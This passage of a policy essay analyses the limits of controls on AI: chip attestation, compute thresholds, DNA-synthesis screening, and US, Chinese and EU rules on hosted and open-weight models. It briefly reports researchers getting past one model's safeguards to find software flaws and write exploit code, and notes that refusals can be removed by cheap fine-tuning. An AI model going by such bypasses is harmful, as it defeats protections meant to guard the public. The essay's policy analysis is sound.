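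The Chip Security Act would require less. The version that a House committee approved in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would require exported chips to have a mechanism that can reliably show whether they have been diverted, starting within a year of the bill becoming law. The mechanism could be a location check or just "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, who says she is not a lawyer, argues that inspectors should arrive at random or with very little notice, as nuclear inspectors can, and that the deadlines are too long. The bill leaves the choice of mechanism to the Commerce Department, so the requirement could range from an annual visit to continuous checks.

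Even a good mechanism wouldn't cover the chips already in use, because engineers can't add new circuits to a finished chip. Some existing chips could get location software, but their owners would have to cooperate. If the computing power sold doubles every year and nobody throws away old chips, half of all computing power would still lack the mechanism a year after every new chip starts to include it, a quarter after two years and an eighth after three. The older chips would still be as powerful as before, and better training methods would let their owners do more with them.

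Attestation also raises a privacy problem much like that of printers' tracking dots. The location of a company's chips might reveal where it is expanding, and a log of its computing jobs could reveal much about its research. Governments could use the same system to watch dissidents, or to switch off chips in another country's hospitals during a dispute. In August 2025, after Chinese officials had questioned Nvidia about possible back doors, Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, argued that building in a kill switch would help hackers and hostile states, and compared the idea to the Clipper chip. Nvidia was anxious to keep its Chinese customers, but the comparison is fair, since foreign buyers would have as little reason to want these chips as they had to want Clipper phones.

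The objection is much stronger against some designs than others. Confirming once a month that a chip is still in Singapore reveals little to a government that approved its shipment there. Recording every job the chip runs would be far more intrusive, but enforcing a limit on running dangerous models would probably require monitoring closer to that.

### How falling requirements erode a fixed limit

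Several rules and proposals use the number of floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) in a training run as a rough measure of danger. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The proposal's estimate for DeepSeek's R1, which has been available to download since January 2025, is about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the treaty would have banned its training.

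The problem with any such number is that developers keep finding ways to do more with less. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as Epoch AI's researchers estimate, a run that needs F operations today will fit under a limit of F₀ after

t = 8 × log₂(F/F₀) months.

| Computing needed today | Time until it fits under 10^24 |
| --- | --- |
| 4 × 10^24 (DeepSeek R1) | 16 months |
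| 10^25 (the EU threshold) | 27 months |
| 10^26 | 53 months |

A model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take only 10^22 after 53 months, so under the treaty's original limits it would go from the threshold for a ban to needing no approval. The November rule has the same weakness, because in two years 760 H100s could do training that would take about 6,000 today.

An authority could keep lowering its limits, and this would work for a while. But the rules would gradually extend to universities, small companies and eventually hobbyists, becoming harder to enforce and less popular. To avoid this, the treaty also restricts research into better training methods. That might keep the existing limits effective, but it means policing ideas, which the NSA found very difficult with cryptography.

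Limits on running models also weaken over time. Gomes cites estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Epoch AI more recently estimated an average of 13-fold. Some of the decline comes from cheaper chips and competition, which don't reduce the number of chips needed, but smaller models have also become much more capable. A limit of 16 H100s makes K3 hard to run privately, but it may not hinder anyone running an equally capable model two or three years later.

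Removing a model's refusals takes so little fine-tuning that no plausible threshold would catch it. Gomes points out that EU guidelines put obligations on people who modify a model only if the change is significant, and this change is too small to qualify.

Chips are therefore a chokepoint, but each year they do less to restrict access to any given AI ability. By the determined-actor test, chip controls can probably delay a well-funded company by months, and perhaps longer if smuggling falls sharply. They are most effective at limiting who can train the newest and largest models, and do little to stop someone from running a model small enough for a few ordinary machines.

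### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

For biological weapons, the scarce input may be a physical material instead of a chip. Someone who learns from an AI model how to make a virus still has to obtain its genetic material. Researchers routinely order DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence, and those companies can check orders before filling them.

A provider's software compares the requested sequence with databases of genes from dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If it finds a close match, a biologist examines the order, since harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. The provider also checks who the customer is and whether they have a good reason to want the material. It can then fill the order, ask for more information, or refuse and tell the authorities.

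Much of the gene-synthesis industry screens orders voluntarily. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009, follow a common screening protocol and say they account for about 80 percent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. Screening costs money, so a provider that skips it can charge slightly less. A DNA company gains little beyond a better reputation by turning customers away, whereas the printers who enforced the Stationers' rules had a monopoly to protect.

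Voluntary screening has also been unreliable. In an authorized test by MIT researchers in 2023, 36 of 38 providers shipped material that good screening should have stopped. Screening software also needs updating as AI improves. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers described a weakness in this software that AI protein-design tools had exposed. The team had already told the software's makers, and the updated versions caught about 97 percent of the sequences most likely to be dangerous.

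The US government has encouraged screening mainly through its research funding. A 2024 framework told scientists with federal grants to buy only from providers that screen their orders and customers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline, which left laboratories unsure what to follow. A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in early 2026 would have the Commerce Department require providers to screen, whoever the customer is.

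The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states to become law. A common EU rule would mean that careful providers no longer had to compete with less careful ones inside the single market, though buyers could still order from providers outside it.

Benchtop synthesizers could weaken these controls because they make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so an outside company may not see the order. Most produce only short pieces, often around a hundred letters, and joining them into something longer takes time and skill. In 2023 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, expected machines that could make pieces of several thousand letters to arrive within two to five years. Moving production into laboratories would resemble the shift from disc factories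 to home disc burners, although a synthesizer costs far more than a disc burner and few people have any use for one.

So far, only a few companies make synthesizers, and they could build screening into the machines and sell them only to laboratories they have checked. The 2024 American framework asked manufacturers to do much of this. Screening is more promising here than software that looks for gun parts in 3D-printing files, because dangerous genes are easier to list than all the shapes a gun part can take. Many synthesizers also need the manufacturer's own chemical cartridges, so a company that sells a laboratory new ones every few weeks can keep checking who is using the machine and can stop supplying it.

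## Laws on releasing and using open-weight models

Governments can also regulate AI models directly, rather than the chips or DNA people need to make use of them. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that cut off foreigners' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) calls this the first time the United States applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips.

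### The June directive

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and had gone on general sale three days earlier. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only selected organizations could use it. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

The letter took effect immediately and required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

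On 26 June the department restored access to Mythos for some American organizations that run critical infrastructure, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, and staff and computing power for testing. Egypt Independent's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026), a CNN story, reports that the White House had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners.

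This was producer control at its most effective. One letter to one company took a product away from customers all over the world for 18 days. But it did nothing about other models with the ability that had alarmed officials. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration code. (Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look small.)

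Z.ai released GLM-5.2 to its paying subscribers the next day and published the weights on 16 June, according to Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. Z.ai promised "no regional limits, technical access without borders" on the model's page, Hugging Face's *GLM 5.2 FP8*. Graylin and Rosenwasser see this as a deliberate response to Washington. But training a model with 753 billion parameters takes much longer than a day, so at most Z.ai chose the release date and slogan in response.

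GLM-5.2 was only about as good at hacking as a Claude model from February, so it could not replace Fable. But a company that had downloaded it did not risk losing access because of a letter from the US government. R Street's *Model Panic* argues that the shutdown helped Chinese developers of open-weight models and undermined the global adoption of American AI by showing that the US government had, in effect, a kill switch for it.

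The legal basis for the letter was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, though the letter covered all foreigners. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that none needed to.

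It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, BIS took the view that using software remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the counterargument that access amounts to handing over the technology, because distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers, but finds it weak. A programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

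On 23 June, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada sued over the letter. The government lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

### Published weights under export law

American export rules generally don't cover software or technology that is already available to the public. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 followed the same principle. It would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, but Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* notes that it left out open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, so each strong open release would have reduced the number of models it covered.

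BIS never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in its November 2026 rule on data centers abroad. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, conclude that Washington has no legal tool for controlling model weights. This is slightly overstated for weights that a developer keeps private, because sending those to a foreigner probably counts as releasing technology, but it is much closer to the truth for published weights.

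In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) agrees that developers lose control once they publish, but thinks export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Candidates under the existing rules include chips and the overseas data centers that use them, which BIS can control, and transfers of private weights abroad by American developers, which it can probably stop. Both controls have to take effect before the developer publishes the weights.

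The government could also narrow the exemption for public material. It has already done this for ready-to-print gun files, which need a licence before anyone posts them openly. A similar exception for model weights could stop an American company from publishing a dangerous model, but it would do little about Moonshot or Z.ai, which don't need an American licence to upload weights they trained in China.

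Such a rule would also revive the question from Bernstein's 1990s case, because it would require permission before publication. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech but wants any licensing system to include protections for speech. The February 2026 ruling on gun files, that the First Amendment doesn't protect purely functional code, would help the government, because weights are about as functional as code can be and hardly anyone reads them to learn the developer's ideas.

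### The July dispute over Chinese models

In August 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed export controls on open-weight models. According to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025), he wanted the United States to export such models, not ban them. Kimi K3 changed attitudes in Washington less than a year later. After Kratsios accused its developer, Moonshot, of distilling Claude, officials discussed several ways to restrict Chinese models, with different legal effects.

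The first was to put Chinese developers on the Entity List, which prevents listed companies from receiving American technology without a licence. On 24 July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that some of them seemed certain to be listed. But listing a company doesn't stop Americans from downloading the models it gives away. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, has been on the list since January 2025 and has published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 since then.

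Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were also possible. Sanctions could bar Americans from all dealings with a developer, but the law behind most sanctions exempts "informational materials", and users of published weights could argue that the exemption covers the weights. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) treats Bessent's warning that "open source is not open season on American IP" as an argument about trade.

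The most forceful proposal, described in Lawfare, was an order that would have made American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Few people can afford to run K3 themselves, so most American users would have lost access to it. The order would have done much less to stop criminals from using it, since they could rent machines abroad.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organizations replied on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They admitted that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that outsiders can find and fix problems in open models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked the government to give researchers and startups more computing power and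 to avoid "premature restrictions". More than 200 others later signed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Google and OpenAI, which had not signed at first, joined over the weekend.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website, writing that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous abilities a public good. A ban on their use by American businesses would not make anyone safer, he argued, because the people likely to misuse them are not legitimate American businesses. He proposed three measures instead:

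- Stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
- Act against distillation on an industrial scale.
- Require safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Amodei also disputed the letter's claim that openness helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and wanted the question settled by testing each model.

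Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. The first two measures would slow the Chinese companies that undercut its prices. But Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese models, which he acknowledged would have helped Anthropic more directly. Nvidia also had a financial interest, since it sells chips used to run open models. Because both sides had money at stake, it is more useful to look at what each measure would do.

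A ban on American use is the weakest of the proposals on safety grounds. Banks and software companies would obey it, but it would be nearly impossible to enforce against a hacker with a downloaded copy. Nobody claims that the main danger from K3 is American businesses using it to write software. The encryption controls also restricted ordinary users, but in that case the government wanted ordinary foreign users to have weaker encryption.

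### China's draft controls

The Chinese government can do more than the US government to stop the release of the strongest open models, because Chinese companies make most of them. On 16 October 2026, the Chinese government published a draft of new export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI.

*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, describes two levels of export control. Companies could not export core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, or from AI agents that serve defense, central government work or critical information systems. They would need a licence to export technologies on a second, restricted list, which a Chinese researcher quoted in the article says includes "important" large models.

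The draft covers models that contain restricted technology and are deployed abroad, but not access through websites, apps or APIs (connections that let one program send requests to another). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, points out that companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba could therefore keep selling their services to foreigners. The American position in June was almost the reverse.

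| Rule | Foreigners using a hosted model | Sending private weights abroad | Publishing new weights | Weights already public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Not covered | Licence for the most powerful closed models | Exempt | Exempt |
| US letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Licence for two models | Licence for two models | Not addressed | Not addressed |
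| China's draft, October 2026 | Exempt | Ban or licence for listed technologies | Unclear | Exempt |

The draft exempts technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers, so it does not cover K3 or GLM-5.3. Its effect on new models is less clear. The ministry also promised simplified licensing for exports of open-source technology, which implies that some developers might need permission before they publish for the first time. CNAS, the Washington think tank that published *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), called the draft a potential shift in Beijing's support for open weights in later commentary.

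Companies have had to register certain technology transfers since the day the draft was published, but most of the draft depends on final rules. The public could comment until 15 November, when the catalogue was still a proposal. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so the draft did not immediately stop large open releases.

Chinese scholars and officials have been discussing a broader system of tiered release. At a meeting that a court of the Supreme People's Court convened in May, the law professor Chen Bing proposed three levels. Developers of basic models would only have to file paperwork. Frontier models would face a security assessment and export controls, and developers would normally keep the most sensitive models closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a ban on publishing any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer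 systems. Cheung and Wang stress that none of this has become law.

Reuters reported in July that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. According to CNAS, the options went as far as barring public release. Officials at the meetings also raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence.

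Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to crack down, because the state already watches the platforms on which dissidents would have to organize. He thinks a serious cyberattack or a demonstration of an AI-designed pathogen would be more likely to change officials' minds. They may also feel they have time, because if the best Chinese models trail American ones by about six months, the Americans will probably run into any new danger first.

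That last argument is less reassuring than it sounds. An American developer can withdraw a closed model when something goes wrong, but if Chinese officials learn of a danger one month after a Chinese developer has published an open-weight model with the same ability, they can do nothing about the copies. They would need to use the six months to test for the danger before publication.

If China closed its strongest models, open-weight models would probably fall further behind the frontier than they would under any American rule now under discussion. Mistral and Amazon would still release open weights, but their models are less capable than the Chinese ones. Foreign users would keep every model already released, and Chinese companies would lose customers who chose their models because nobody could cut off access.

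### European duties for developers of open models

The European Union lets developers publish weights without permission, but its AI Act imposes duties on anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is. Those duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

Developers of ordinary open models do not have to prepare the technical documents that the act requires for closed models, provided that the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and that the weights and basic information about its design are public. They still need a policy for respecting copyright and a public summary of the training data. The Commission interprets "open" strictly in its guidelines. A licence that requires large users to negotiate separate terms doesn't qualify, so K3's licence probably doesn't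 either.

The exemption does not cover models with what the act calls systemic risk. Their developers have to test them, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The last duty makes little sense for a model that anyone can download, but the others are at least as important for open models as for closed ones.

The act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, which may miss some important models. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per token for each parameter the model uses to process that token. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters but uses only about 40 billion for each token. If Z.ai trained it on 30 trillion tokens (a guess), training took about 6 × (40 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^24 operations, below the threshold. The Commission can still designate such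 a model on other grounds, but it has to make that decision itself.

The Commission can fine a model's developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer to withdraw or recall a model. For a closed model, such an order would work much as the June letter did. For an open model, the developer could take down the download page, but the Commission could do little more about copies already downloaded than Stability AI could about copies of Stable Diffusion.

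A Chinese startup with no European office might ignore a fine. The Commission's guidelines partly address this by moving the duties to a company that is easier to find. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU from its market, a European company that builds the model into a product sold there takes on the developer's obligations. Many such companies will lack the skills to test a frontier model, so they may choose a different model.

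### Testing before release

Because a developer can't patch downloaded copies, testing an open model has to come before publication to be of much use.

American policy, however, currently treats open models more leniently. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review in which companies give the government up to 30 days to examine a frontier model's hacking abilities before release. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that open-weight models from American companies are exempt and that the White House has no plans to publish details of the process.

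The exemption is defensible today, because American open models are well behind the best closed ones and a review takes time. As a general rule, though, it exempts the models that most need review, since their developers can't correct a mistake after release. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* makes a similar argument. It calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that the industry's July campaign "overshot its mark" if it meant that developers of open models should be exempt from duties to reduce risk.

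American states have gone further in some respects. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027. Neither law requires models to pass a test. China already requires a security assessment before companies offer an AI service to the Chinese public, and more than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. Much of that system concerns political content, and it did not prevent the release of GLM-5.3.

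Amodei's proposal is stricter because it would make testing compulsory for both open and closed models. He conceded that it would work only if it were global and China took part. He thought this cooperation possible on biological weapons, which threaten China too. The United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents in September, but they are still far from agreeing on a test.

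The test would be difficult to design. For an open model, testers would have to retrain the model to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and then decide how much danger is too much. CNAS warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities, some judgments may be wrong, and that an open model that passes a badly designed test still spreads around the world. A test that is too strict might also deprive a hospital or a small security company of the only good model it can run privately.

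In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) prefers rewarding safe models to prohibiting dangerous ones. The government would promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models met set standards for performance and safety, and would pay only once the models were delivered. Closed developers could also sell the right to distill their models.

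This might well attract businesses away from Chinese models, as Spotify attracted people away from file sharing. But legal music services could succeed without converting every pirate, whereas a safer open model doesn't help much if a criminal can still download a less safe one. Hedlin argues more convincingly that the United States would find it easier to negotiate common rules with China if the rules also applied to American frontier open models.

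### Duties of hosts and users

Once weights are public, the law can still restrict the people who distribute them, run them for others or misuse them. Laws on AI-made sexual images are the best available example, because open image generators have circulated since 2022.

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a real person without consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026 it has also required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law applies whichever model produced the image, so it still covers images made with open models. Britain introduced legislation in 2025 that would apply to the tools themselves, making it a crime to possess, make or distribute an AI tool designed to produce images of child abuse, with up to five years in prison. That could cover a model fine-tuned for the purpose,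 but not the general model it started from.

Enforcement has worked best against businesses. In 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that "undress" people in photographs. The sites had received about 200 million visits in six months. By June 2025 ten of them had gone offline or blocked users in California. Sites like these are easy to replace, but they depend on advertising, payment and web hosting companies, any of which can stop serving them.

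Payment companies had more influence than any court over Civitai, a site where people share altered image models. In May 2025, under pressure from these companies, Civitai banned models made to imitate real people. Users then moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, according to the news site 404 Media. The files survived, though the ban made them harder to find for a while.

Police have also caught individual offenders. In February 2025 a Danish-led police operation across 19 countries resulted in 25 arrests and identified 273 suspects. They were customers of a man who made images of child abuse with AI and sold access to them online. In 2024 federal prosecutors in Wisconsin charged a man with using Stable Diffusion to make such images on his own computer. Investigators found him after Instagram reported his account, which he had allegedly used to send some of the images to a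 boy.

The Wisconsin case also shows a limit of US law. In 2025 a judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images, ruling that the Constitution protects private possession of obscene material at home when no real child appears in it. The charges of producing and distributing the images went ahead, and the government appealed the dismissal.

In most of these cases, investigators had something to follow outside the offender's home, such as a website, a payment or an account. Someone who makes images on a home computer and shows them to nobody leaves much less evidence. English prosecutors after 1695 had a similar problem with pamphlets, except that a printer had to distribute copies to make any money. The number of AI-generated abuse videos that the Internet Watch Foundation confirmed rose steeply in 2025, so the arrests and closures have not stopped production. They may have kept the worst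 services away from casual users, but there is no good estimate of how many people would otherwise have used them.

Duties on hosts could work better for large language models, at least for now, because nearly everyone who uses a model as big as K3 depends on a cloud company. A law could require those companies to filter dangerous requests, verify customers who want advanced hacking or biology help, and act on reports of misuse, whichever country the model came from.

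Hosts who feared prosecution would probably block too much, as Wu's account of intermediary liability predicts. A filter that refused everything resembling an attack would have prevented Hugging Face from using a hosted copy of GLM-5.2 to investigate its own break-in. The law could reduce this problem by protecting hosts that take reasonable precautions and by letting verified defenders use a less restricted service. It would also have to cover companies that rent out bare servers, whose customers can run a model without any filter. Those companies can't easily see what a customer is running, and many customers pay them for that privacy.
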